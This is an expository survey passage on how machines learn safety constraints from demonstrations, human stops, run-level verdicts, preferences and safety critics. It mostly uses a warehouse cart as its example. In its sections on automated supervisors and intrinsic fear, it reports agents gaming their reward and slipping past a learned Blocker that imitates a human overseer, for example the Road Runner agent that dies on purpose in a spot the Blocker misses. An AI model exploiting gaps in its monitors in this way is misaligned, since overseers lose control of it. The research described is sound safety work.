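The proof starts with a lemma about two experts who want the same reward. One must avoid only the failure set, and the other must avoid the whole unsafe set. The lemma shows that the same policies are best for both. Entering the unsafe set always leads to failure, so the first expert must stay out of it too. The second expert automatically avoids the failure set because the unsafe set contains it. An observer therefore can't tell from their behaviour which instruction each expert received. Under either instruction, a careful driver never takes the cart within half a metre of the edge at 2 m/s, even though the cart is still on the platform.

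The first half of this argument holds only if demonstrators never rely on luck. A driver who gambles on the floor being dry may pass through part of the unsafe set and still stop in time, which would make that part look permitted.

The main theorem describes an ideal version of Kim and colleagues' game. It assumes that the learner solves its task perfectly and that the constraint can be any function of the state. It also assumes that the expert acts with enough randomness to visit every state outside the unsafe set at least occasionally. The learner starts with no constraint and visits every state. The function that best separates the learner's states from the expert's gives each state s the score

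log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ is how often each of them visits it. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes and finite everywhere else, so after a single round the infinite scores mark exactly the unsafe set.

Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that a real expert is unlikely to visit every safe state. With several tasks, the demonstrations only need to cover the safe states collectively, which is easier but still demanding. If they did cover every safe state, any unvisited state would have to be unsafe, whether or not demonstrators had a reason to enter it. In practice, a state may be unvisited only because nobody had a reason to go there.

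They simulated two cars driving past a round obstacle to see how close a real algorithm comes to this ideal. Both had a normal forward speed of 0.6, and a disturbance such as wind could push them by up to 0.6 in each direction. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5, so it could back away at 0.9. The sluggish car could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could back away at just 0.1 and the disturbance could easily overpower it. It also turned more slowly.

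Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations, each with its own start and goal, from expert programs that were given the obstacle's location. They ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on the demonstrations for each car and compared the results with unsafe sets from a standard solver. The learned constraints resembled the solver's sets, and the sluggish car's constraint was larger than the agile car's. The agile car's unsafe set was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues think this explains why other researchers, who often tested agile machines, believed they were recovering the failure set.

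The match was only approximate, mainly because the demonstrations did not cover the whole space. The researchers stopped at about 200 tasks because each extra one would have required training another complete policy in every round. Training that many policies is a lot of computation for a car whose state has only three numbers, two for position and one for heading.

### Using the constraint on another machine

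Because the unsafe set depends on the machine, a constraint learned from one machine may not be safe to reuse on another. Suppose engineers learn a constraint from a cart that brakes at 2 m/s² and use it to train a policy for a cart that brakes at 1 m/s². At 2 m/s, the learned boundary is 1 m from the edge, but the second cart needs 2 m to stop. If its controller waited until the boundary to brake, the cart would go over the edge.

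However, training a new policy under the borrowed constraint is harmless as long as the training uses the weaker cart's real brakes. To stay out of the forbidden region, the policy must learn to start braking 2 m from the edge, as it would with the correct constraint. By the time the cart is 1 m from the edge, it has slowed to about 1.4 m/s, and at that speed the borrowed boundary is only 0.5 m from the edge.

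By contrast, borrowing a constraint from a weaker machine makes a stronger one too cautious. A constraint learned from the weaker cart would keep the stronger one 2 m from the edge at 2 m/s, although it needs only 1 m to stop. If there is a shelf in that extra metre, the stronger cart may have to move very slowly to reach it.

Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusions about transferring a constraint from a very agile machine to a less agile one, and from a sluggish machine to a more agile one. They also call the transfer from a moderately agile machine to a sluggish one over-cautious, but their own definitions imply that it is harmless. A policy that keeps the sluggish machine out of its own unsafe set also keeps it out of the moderately agile machine's smaller unsafe set, so the borrowed constraint rules out nothing extra, as with the weaker cart above.

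One proposed way to recover the failure set is to learn a constraint from each of several machines and keep only the states that all of them avoid. This would help if the machines were agile in different ways, for example if one braked well and another turned well. If they differed only in their brakes, the result would be the unsafe set of the machine with the best brakes.

### Learning without unsafe data

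In both versions of the game, the policy player keeps trying actions that may turn out to be forbidden. That is fine in a simulator but not on a real platform with an edge. "Offline" methods learn from a fixed set of records instead. The main existing one, ICSDICE, still needs a second set of runs from policies that may have broken the constraint, which someone has to collect.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer constraints from safe demonstrations with a method called counterfactual KKT. It first uses the demonstrations to train a model of how the machine responds to its controls. It then randomly changes the actions in 24-step stretches of the demonstrations and uses the model to predict what would have happened. It scores each prediction by its reward, including an estimate of the reward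 after the 24 steps. The method keeps the alternatives that score higher than the demonstrator's own actions and treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour.

A lemma justifies this step by showing that any alternative better than an optimal demonstrator's choice must break some constraint, because the demonstrator would otherwise have chosen it. The lemma assumes that the demonstrator, the model and the estimate of future reward are all perfect. Zhang and colleagues don't expect any of these assumptions to hold in practice, so they checked the alternatives that the method kept against the true constraints of five simulated robots. On every robot, at least 92% of those alternatives contained a violation.

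The second part of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. They imply that if a small change to that solution would earn more reward, a constraint must forbid the change. A driver who is in a hurry on an empty road but never goes above 50 km/h has probably reached a speed limit. The method trains a neural network to fit both kinds of evidence, so that it gives high values to the forbidden alternatives and its boundary explains why the demonstrator didn't earn more reward.

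The two parts correct each other's errors. When Zhang and colleagues used only the alternatives, the network ranked states by danger well but rejected every state in the test data, so the robots made almost no progress. When they used only the KKT conditions, the network was too permissive on four of the five robots.

They first compared the full method, Counterfactual KKT, with other offline methods in four simulated mazes. They scored each method by dividing the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions by the total area the two regions covered. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for an adapted imitation method called SMODICE. They marked the top-scoring 15% of each map as forbidden, so these figures show how well each method ranked locations, not where it would have set the cutoff itself. When a planner used the maps to find routes, the share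 of time spent in forbidden areas was 4% to 9% with Counterfactual KKT and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it was as high as 6% in one maze because the controller cut corners when following the routes.

They then ran the five simulated robots for 1,000 steps at a time and counted the steps on which each one broke its constraint.

| Robot | What it must not do | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
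| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant (four legs) | Move forward too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant (four legs) | Turn its joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Bend its foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | Go back past a set point | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker (two legs) | Move forward too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 |

These are reductions of 34.6% to 96.8%, and counterfactual KKT learned its constraints from a fifth as much data. The improvement on the half-cheetah may be chance, because results varied widely across the ten training runs. On the walker, SMODICE had only 37.6 violations, though it earned much less reward.

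The largest improvement was on the ant with the speed limit. The ant earns reward for moving forward, so better-scoring alternatives exceed that limit. The same is true of the walker, but it still had the most violations of the five. The half-cheetah's position responds slowly to a change of action. None of its alternatives broke the constraint on the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last step.

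This is an advance in learning a constraint safely, but the tests don't show that a robot could learn its whole task without unsafe data. To compare the methods fairly, Zhang and colleagues filtered the lower-quality runs with each learned constraint, then trained the final policies partly on what remained. The walker still broke its constraint on about 7% of steps, which would be far too often if crossing it meant going over an edge.

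### Imperfect demonstrators and unknown rewards

If the demonstrator isn't perfect, she may simply have missed a better alternative. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, an earlier paper whose method also treats better alternatives as forbidden, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) deal with this by assuming that the engineers know how far from the best the demonstrator might be. Suppose she takes 11 minutes and could be up to 10% slower than the best permitted route. That route could then take as little as 10 minutes, so only routes under 10 minutes are certain to break a constraint. A route of 10.5 minutes might be safe.

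Discarding all doubtful routes can leave very little to learn from, so Chou and colleagues also tried assigning each one a probability of being forbidden. They tested this with people steering a car around an obstacle in a driving simulator. The resulting map located the obstacle but had the largest error of any in their experiments.

Demonstrators who sometimes break the constraint cause a different problem. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm drops a forbidden square from its candidates if even one demonstration passes through it. Kim and colleagues' game compares total costs, so a few violations don't rule out the right constraint. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint. Its policy still earned more reward than the expert's and was just as safe, though that is a weak guarantee if the expert is careless.

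*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) learns from bad demonstrations instead of trying to tolerate them. A person sorts the runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says roughly how far apart the groups are. The algorithm then looks for penalties that produce the same ranking and similar gaps. It can therefore learn that hitting a pedestrian is much worse than brushing against a branch, which a simple list of forbidden states can't express. But the method needs examples of bad behaviour, and a person has to judge how bad they are.

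The assumption that the engineers know the reward is harder to drop. If a driver always goes around a patch of floor, she may be obeying a constraint, or she may prefer that route. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most methods assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits.

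One alternative is to learn the reward first. Scobee and Sastry did this with the empty floor, but their method works only if engineers have records from before the hazard appeared. Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with one learned by a neural network, and violations for the ant with the joint limit rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per 1,000 steps. Violations fell to 67.0 when the network was also trained on how the reward changes with small changes in the state and action, but that training used the true reward, which engineers wouldn't have if the reward were unknown.

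*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) takes a more cautious approach that needs no reward. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the learner use only mixtures of the safe behaviour in the demonstrations. They object that such a learner can't generalise and may do very badly on a new task. If the driver has delivered only to shelves A and B, no mixture of those trips will reach shelf C. The method may still be the right choice for a machine that repeats a few tasks and could do serious harm.

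*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents an algorithm for settings where the reward is known. The algorithm balances staying close to the demonstrations against the extra reward from steps that might be unsafe.

### How much demonstrations can settle

Even perfect demonstrations and a known reward may leave several constraints that fit equally well. Chou and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-by-5 grid, which has about 34 million possible forbidden regions. Four safe demonstrations reduced these to 256, and adding all the shorter routes the demonstrators had passed up left three. Those three differed in only two squares, and no further task could have distinguished them, because no shorter route passed through just one of the two squares.

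They also prove that demonstrations can establish for certain only the outer layer of a forbidden region, no thicker than the distance the machine covers in one time step. A machine has to cross that layer to reach the interior, so the layer is enough to explain why the demonstrator stayed out. This limit is usually harmless, because a machine that never crosses the outer layer never reaches the interior.

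Kim and colleagues work out that identifying a constraint completely generally takes as many different experts as there are combinations of state and action. Each expert must earn as much reward as the constraint permits, and must be able to earn more without it. Scobee and Sastry's small grid has 81 squares and 8 possible moves, so it would need 648 experts.

Kim and colleagues reply that a machine needs the right constraint only where its tasks will take it, so identifying the constraint completely is the wrong goal. They prove that if new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, enough demonstrated tasks will make the machine nearly as safe and as successful as the experts on average. However, a machine that is safe on average can still be dangerous on a particular task, and the guarantee no longer applies if the distribution of tasks changes, such as when the warehouse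 opens a new loading bay.

The algorithm also needs the right facts about each situation. If the cart's records contain only its position and speed, the algorithm can't infer that the driver is avoiding people's feet. It may infer that the floor by the packing tables is off limits even at night, when nobody is there. Or, if the records include one night when she drove through, it may infer that the floor is always safe.

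Engineers can make demonstrations more informative by choosing the tasks. If they ask for deliveries between many points, the shortest routes will cross most of the floor and tempt drivers to cross hazards that nobody had thought to list. But no delivery would tempt a driver to ram a gas cylinder, so the engineers would still have to list that hazard.

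## Human stops and corrections as evidence of danger

An intervention is when a person stops, takes over from or corrects a machine while it is acting. For example, a delivery cart that is still learning might steer towards a gas cylinder, which a skilled driver would never do. A person watching would press the stop button, and this would give the engineers a record of a hazard they would not have found from deliveries alone.

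### What a stop records

A supervisor stops the cart because of what she expects to happen next, and the stop prevents anyone from finding out whether she was right. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a formula for her decision:

P(stop in state s) = 1 − exp(−α × D), where D = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ]

D is the total danger she expects if the machine continues from state s with its current policy. The number α measures how readily she reacts, and γ measures how far ahead she looks. Suppose the cart is certain to go over the edge unless she stops it, the fall counts as 1 unit of danger, and α is 1.

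| Steps until the fall | Chance of a stop at that step if γ = 0.8 | Chance of a stop at that step if γ = 0.98 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1% | 49% |
| 5 | 28% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 62% |

She gets a new chance to stop the cart at every step, so with γ at 0.98 she will almost certainly stop it early. With γ at 0.8 she usually lets it get closer.

The formula multiplies α by the costs, so doubling α and halving every cost leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A learner therefore can't tell from stops alone whether the situation is dangerous or the supervisor is nervous. D also depends on what the supervisor expects the machine to do. If its braking improves, she may no longer worry about a state in which she used to stop it, and the old records will make that state look more dangerous than it now is.

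Suppose people judge the risk of a fall correctly and stop the cart as soon as the risk reaches 10%. Without the stop, about 90 of 100 such cases would have ended without harm. A learner that labels all 100 states unsafe treats a 10% risk as a certainty. If the risk for a cart moving at 2 m/s is 10% at 3 m from the edge and 50% at 1.5 m, the learned boundary will be at 3 m.

A boundary at 3 m reflects how much risk the supervisors accept and may lie well outside the unsafe set, though it may be a sensible place to stop if a fall could kill someone. If the cart stopped in time when they pressed the button, it still had room to stop that day. The engineers also see outcomes only for runs that the supervisors allow to continue, so they can check their estimates of small risks against outcomes but not their estimates of large ones.

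Simulation can estimate some of what would have happened without human intervention. When a test driver took over from one of Google's self-driving cars, Google replayed the situation in a simulator, according to Fortune (2016). Electrek reports that in 13 of 69 takeovers, the car would have hit something. It would have been at fault in 10 of those, two of which involved traffic cones. The other 56 takeovers, or 81%, would have ended without contact. These figures depend on Google's own simulator and its assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, but they suggest that treating every takeover as a prevented crash would be badly wrong.

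### Training a machine to copy the stops

A person can't watch a learning machine forever, so Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to automate the supervisor. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

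In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, one of the researchers oversaw a new agent as it played in slow motion, for about four and a half hours per game. If the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block anything even slightly suspicious and relaxed it only as far as the agent needed to learn the game. The Blocker then permanently replaced the human overseer.

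In Pong and Space Invaders, supervised agents learned to play well without any catastrophes, while unsupervised agents had more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that earlier training had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Agents that received large penalties but were not blocked still caused occasional catastrophes, because they gradually forgot how bad the outcome was and had to relearn it.

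Results were worse in Road Runner, where an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the second. The first Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't classify this as dangerous, presumably because the scene looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

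Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. That is a fiftyfold improvement on the rate without oversight, which was one in 200, but it is still far too many deaths for a method meant to prevent all of them. The agent found the gaps in the Blocker's learned boundary by trying many things at random and keeping whatever earned points, without any intent to deceive.

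The labour cost is a more general problem. Saunders and colleagues calculate it as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The middle number, 166, was small because a new agent attempts catastrophic actions often. It rose to about 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. If the agent had been that cautious from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A person therefore has to watch a safer machine for longer to learn anything about its remaining failures.

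The overseer could also prevent all three catastrophes at the last moment. In the terms used for the cart, the unsafe set was hardly larger than the failure set. Saunders and colleagues point out that losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. An overseer who waits until a loss is imminent will block the wrong action, and so will a network that copies her.

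### Inferring the danger behind a stop, or just avoiding stops

Poletti and colleagues use their formula in reverse to estimate from the stops which features of the situation the supervisor considers dangerous. They also count runs without a stop as evidence of safety. In a simulated arena with one goal and five hazards, a robot that learned this way from 100 rounds of feedback earned about five times as much reward as the best robot trained only to reach the goal. The simulated supervisor followed the same formula that the learner assumed, so the test shows that the inference works when the formula is right.

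The study tested the formula by asking 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of a robot and say whether and when they would stop it. In three of the four videos with plotted stopping times, the formula came close to the volunteers' median time for at least one of several values of γ. This was a lenient test, since a different value of γ could fit each video. Volunteers watching the same video also chose different stopping times, so one value of α and γ won't describe everyone.

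A simpler approach skips the inference and trains the machine to avoid being stopped. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows why this often isn't enough. It describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and those with the fewest stops form one of its faces, edges or corners. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, the policies with the fewest stops shrink to a single point, and the machine has to learn the task correctly. If she stops only one dangerous move, a huge number of policies remain, and many of them are useless.

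Pronovost and colleagues use the example of a simulated lunar lander that a supervisor stops if it descends too fast near the ground. The lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether when trained with RLIF, a method that only avoids stops, but it landed when trained with their own method, RIFT. RIFT subtracts a point for each stop and also penalises the lander for departing from the policy it had before the feedback began. That policy already contained some information about how to land.

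An action can also be forbidden in this analysis even if nobody ever stopped it, because it leads to states where a stop is unavoidable. If the supervisor stops the cart whenever it comes within 3 m of the edge, and the cart needs 1 m to brake from 2 m/s, it has to start braking 4 m from the edge to avoid being stopped. The supervisor's caution moves the forbidden region outwards, just as a larger failure set would.

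RIFT outperformed RLIF in several simulated tasks, including when stops came late or when the supervisor sometimes stopped a good action or missed a bad one. But every supervisor in these tests was a program. By default, it stopped the robot when an action's expected reward was too far below the best action's, so many of the stops were for poor performance rather than danger. RIFT also depends on a useful starting policy. When Pronovost and colleagues started it with a policy trained only to avoid stops, which succeeded nearly half the time, training with RIFT made almost no difference.

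The lander was safe but failed at its task, while the Road Runner agent earned a high score by finding a way to die that the Blocker missed. Engineers who measure progress by the number of stops would count both as successes. According to Electrek, Google said it was not trying to minimise takeovers, since they help identify what needs improving.

### One verdict on a whole run

Live supervision requires constant attention. Asking someone to judge whether a finished run was safe is easier, but a single verdict doesn't show which step made the run unsafe.

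Low and Kumar's TraCeS divides the blame by estimating, after each step, the probability that the run has been safe so far. Suppose the estimates for four steps are 98%, 97%, 40% and 39%. Dividing each by the one before, starting from 100%, gives factors of 0.98, 0.99, 0.41 and 0.98, so nearly all the blame goes to the third step. Multiplying the factors gives back the 39% for the whole run, which training compares with the human verdict. The logarithms of the factors add up as costs do, so an ordinary algorithm for constrained problems can use them.

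The network keeps a running summary of earlier steps, because the same action may be harmless early in a run but exceed the allowed number of violations later. The method assumes that the probability of safety can never rise again once it falls, which makes sense for broken plates. It would not suit a rule such as keeping a room's average temperature below some limit, since later cooling could bring a high average back down.

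Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, using a program that labeled a run unsafe if it contained more than 25 violations. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that was given the true violations and the limit. TraCeS kept its average violations below 25 on all 12 tasks. It earned between 79% and 99% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward on 11 tasks and more than PPO-Lagrangian on the twelfth. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on five tasks, so giving an algorithm the true violations doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the limit.

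The estimated blame was usually highest in the five steps just after the run exceeded its budget. That is close enough for training, but it shows when the harm occurred, not when it became unavoidable. In the cart example, TraCeS would assign blame to the moment the cart went over the edge, and the training algorithm would still have to learn that the cart should have braked earlier. These tests also counted a run with 25 violations as safe, a standard that would not work for a fall that must never happen.

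### Choosing which runs to show people

TraCeS needed between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs per task, on top of earlier labelled data. If a person took a minute over each run, 5,000 runs would take more than 80 hours. An earlier method, RLSF (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024, *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*), reduces the work by asking about a run only if it contains enough states unlike any that the evaluator has already judged. It sorts similar states into the same bin and checks which bins are still empty, so it asks less often as the machine reaches fewer new states. In a comparison, RLSF used about 1,950 queries on average and gave better results than random or uncertainty-based selection with 2,000.

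RLSF assigns blame more crudely. It divides each run into segments, and the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Every state in the segment gets the same label, and the network treats a state as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Suppose each segment is a whole run, every run starts at the loading bay, and something unsafe happens in 60% of runs. The loading bay will appear in more unsafe runs than safe ones, so the algorithm will mark it unsafe even if nothing unsafe ever happens there.

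More varied data or shorter segments reduce these errors. Chirra and colleagues also prove that, if the feedback covers every state and the evaluator makes no mistakes, the errors are always on the side of caution, so a policy that is safe under the learned costs is also safe under the true ones. This caution reduces reward. On seven of 11 tasks, RLSF came to within about 80% of the performance of the best run of an algorithm that knew the costs. In some of the harder environments, the evaluator had to judge every state separately, which removes much of the effort saved by judging whole segments.

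Low and Kumar ran both methods on eight tasks. The table shows the four in which a robot must not exceed a speed limit. Each cell gives the reward, then the average number of violations per run, for which the budget was 25.

| Robot | True costs known | RLSF | TraCeS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 3,313; 14.4 | 2,221; 5.8 | 2,885; 19.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,008; 2.1 | 2,469; 0.5 | 2,373; 22.4 |
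| Hopper | 1,046; 29.1 | 1,578; 20.4 | 1,611; 17.1 |
| Walker | 2,682; 10.3 | 2,798; 0.3 | 2,211; 24.1 |

TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks and needed fewer labelled runs on six, although RLSF had the advantage of being given the budget. RLSF had fewer violations on five. An engineer who cared mainly about avoiding violations might reasonably prefer RLSF on the walker, where it also earned more reward.

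The costs RLSF learns can sometimes be transferred to another machine. Chirra and colleagues learned costs from a simple point-shaped robot and used them to train Doggo, a robot with a different body. They left out information about the first robot's own movement, so the costs depended only on task features such as nearby obstacles. Doggo stayed about as safe as it did with the true costs but earned 17% to 26% less reward. This avoids much of the problem with constraints learned from careful drivers, whose behaviour depends on the brakes of the cart they drove. An evaluator who marks where harm happened describes the failure set, and the new machine can learn for itself how early to brake.

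### Safety hidden in people's preferences

People can also compare two runs and say which they prefer, without mentioning safety. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider a crowd whose members want different things but all dislike the same dangers. One person may want a cart to hurry and another may want a scenic route past the windows, but neither wants it to hit anyone.

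In this model, each person's reward is a personal part minus a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step. If the personal part is between -r and r per step, two runs of L steps can differ by at most 2Lr in personal reward. If K is larger than 2Lr, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. For runs of 100 steps and personal rewards between -1 and 1 per step, K has to exceed 200. Given enough comparisons, a single reward learned from the whole crowd will then rank every safe run above every unsafe one.

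That reward will also reflect the majority's personal tastes. If most of the comparisons come from people in a hurry, adding the learned reward to a new task will make the cart hurry there too. Lin and Brown instead use the comparisons to learn a set of behaviours, each suited to one kind of person. For a new task, the machine chooses among these behaviours to earn the most task reward. It receives no safety penalty, but every behaviour it can choose was learned from people who avoid the same dangers.

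In six simulated environments, two versions of this method averaged 2% and 3% of the violations committed by a machine trained on task reward alone. They earned 92% and 93% of the reward earned by an algorithm that knew the true safety penalty. Adding the learned reward to the task reward with equal weight resulted in 5% of the violations and 82% of the reward, measured against the same baselines. The difference grew when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others.

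Asking people about safety separately is easier, if engineers can arrange it. A version trained on comparisons that reflected only safety had 1% as many violations as the algorithm that knew the penalty, and earned slightly more reward. Lin and Brown's method is most useful for comparisons already collected for another purpose.

Lin and Brown used programs that followed the assumed model as annotators. When they reversed some of the labels at random, violations increased but task reward hardly changed. This failure is worrying because a company that monitored only deliveries would not notice that its safety data was poor.

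### When supervisors are late, trusting or unable to see

Treating every stop as proof of danger makes the boundary too wide, but slow reactions can make it too narrow. Suppose a supervisor sees danger when the cart is 3 m from the edge and takes half a second to press the button. At 2 m/s, the cart is 2 m from the edge when the stop registers. A learner that labels only the state at that moment will treat the metre in between as safe, even though she had already seen the danger at 3 m. Engineers can correct for this if they know her reaction time, but it varies with how tired or busy she is.

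Trust has a similar effect and is harder to correct. In Poletti and colleagues' formula, the chance of a stop depends on what the supervisor believes the machine will do. With α at 1 and little discounting, she has a 63% chance at each step of stopping a cart that she knows is about to fall. If she is 95% sure that it will brake by itself, the chance drops to about 5%. When she lets the cart continue and it happens to survive, the learner records a safe run, and she probably trusts the cart more next time, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did with their Mars rover.

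Supervisors with different thresholds create contradictions in the data. If one stops the cart at a 5% risk and another at 20%, a state with a 10% risk will look unsafe on the first supervisor's shift and safe on the second's. The learned boundary then depends partly on who worked more hours. Engineers could show both supervisors the same recorded runs, which would reveal the difference, and then estimate a separate α for each.

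None of this helps with a hazard that supervisors can't perceive. A person watching the cart on a screen may not notice a wet floor. Someone standing beside it can't see that its brake pads have worn thin, so she will let it continue at a speed that was safe last month. Adding more supervisors won't help if they all have the same view, because their agreement will make the learner more confident that the state is safe.

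## Finding danger by exploring, and what it costs

Trial and error can reveal hazards that nobody has listed, demonstrated or noticed. For example, a supervisor may not see that the cart's brake pads have worn thin, but this will become clear the first time the cart fails to stop. However, each discovery may involve an accident. A cart that learns about the edge by going over it wrecks its crates, and possibly hurts someone, to gain one example.

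Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) describes the hardest version, in which the machine knows neither how its surroundings work nor where the unsafe states are. Most feedback methods ask people to judge what the machine has already done, so it has to drive into a ditch before anyone can mark the ditch as bad. A person can prevent this by blocking dangerous actions, as in Saunders and colleagues' Atari games, but only while watching.

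### Making one failure count for more

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the chance of future failure from a state and an action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define the risk that it estimates like this:

risk(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure

risk(s, a) = γ × E[ risk(s′, a′) ] otherwise

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. With γ at 0.9, a state certain to lead to failure in one step has a risk of 0.9, one two steps away has a risk of 0.81, and one three steps away has a risk of 0.73. Training repeatedly moves each estimate towards the right-hand side of the equation, so high risk estimates spread backwards from a fall to the states that led to it.

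The discount also determines how far ahead the critic can detect danger. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues set γ to 0.7 and reject actions with a risk above 0.1. An action that leads to certain failure in six steps has a risk of 0.12, so the critic rejects it. If the failure is seven steps away, the risk is 0.08 and the action passes. Suppose the cart chooses an action every 0.05 seconds. At 2 m/s it covers only 60 cm in six steps but needs 1 m to stop, so this critic would start rejecting actions too late.

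Raising γ gives earlier warnings but can make safe and unsafe positions hard to tell apart. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) plotted a similar critic's risk estimates for simulated mazes and found that when γ was too high, the estimated risk spread too far from the walls to separate the two.

The risk of an action also depends on the policy that chooses the actions after it. If the critic learns from early training, when the policy is still clumsy, even a careful action looks dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it is already screening the actions. The unsafe set doesn't have this problem because its definition assumes the best possible control from each state onwards.

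### The failures that earlier methods needed

Neural networks can forget their failures, as Saunders and colleagues' unblocked Atari agents did, and this makes learning by failing even more harmful. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a toy game in which a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player earns more reward higher up but dies by stepping off the top. A standard agent quickly learns to stay on the hill. As it then trains on more experience without deaths, it gradually returns to always walking right and dies again.

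Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that learns to recognise danger. Whenever the agent dies, the algorithm stores the last few states before the death as dangerous and the earlier states of that run as safe. The second network trains on equal numbers of each, so dangerous states always make up half of its training data. The algorithm then penalises the agent according to this network's estimate of danger. On the hill, the algorithm stored five states per death as dangerous, and every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

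The results on Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the agents scored more points and died less often. In Seaquest, they scored more but died about as often as before, and Lipton and colleagues suspect the agents had found a way to trade lives for points, like the agent in Road Runner.

Srinivasan and colleagues instead let many of the failures happen where they do little harm. Their robots first practise an easier task, for example in a simulator, and the critic learns from the failures there. The critic then screens the robot's actions while the robot learns a harder task. A simulated four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 m/s and then learned to walk at 0.4 m/s, falling about 5% of the time. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. In a simpler test, where an agent had to get past two lava pits, the failure rate was 1%.

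Even a 5% rate can mean many falls. The second phase lasted 500,000 steps, in runs of at most 500 steps, so there were at least 1,000 runs. If the 5% is a share of runs, the robot fell at least 50 times while learning the harder task, on top of its falls during practice.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that their method keeps the risk below the chosen threshold throughout learning, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. The critic must be perfect, and the practice data must cover everything the robot meets later. Every non-failure state must also have an action that can lead to another non-failure state. If the outcomes of actions were certain, this last assumption would mean that failure could always be avoided, but the cart can reach states where failure is unavoidable.

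Recovery RL divides the work between a task policy, which ignores safety, and a recovery policy. When the critic rates the task policy's next action as too risky, the recovery policy takes over and steers towards lower risk. Both the critic and the recovery policy start from a file of earlier violations, which somebody has to produce. For a test on a surgical research robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied 6,000 recorded steps, of which 649 contained violations because the researchers had deliberately steered the arm towards the nearest obstacle. For a simulated task of pulling one block out from among others without toppling any, the file had 20,000 steps and 363 violations.

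A much smaller file might have been enough, since the method still did well on the block task with only 1,000 steps, which would contain about 18 violations at the same rate. A deliberate bump at low speed, with a person in charge, is also a much less serious failure than an accidental one in the middle of a task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the real robot. The ratio is useful for comparing methods but doesn't show how many violations occurred. For example, 1,000 successes with 100 violations score about the same as 200 successes with 20.

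The remaining violations had different causes. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 95% of them, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't escape it. On the surgical robot, the violations happened while the recovery policy was inactive, because the critic had failed to detect the danger. An engineer would need to improve the recovery policy for the block task and the critic for the surgical robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where escape is hard to learn, the critic could be used to call a person instead.

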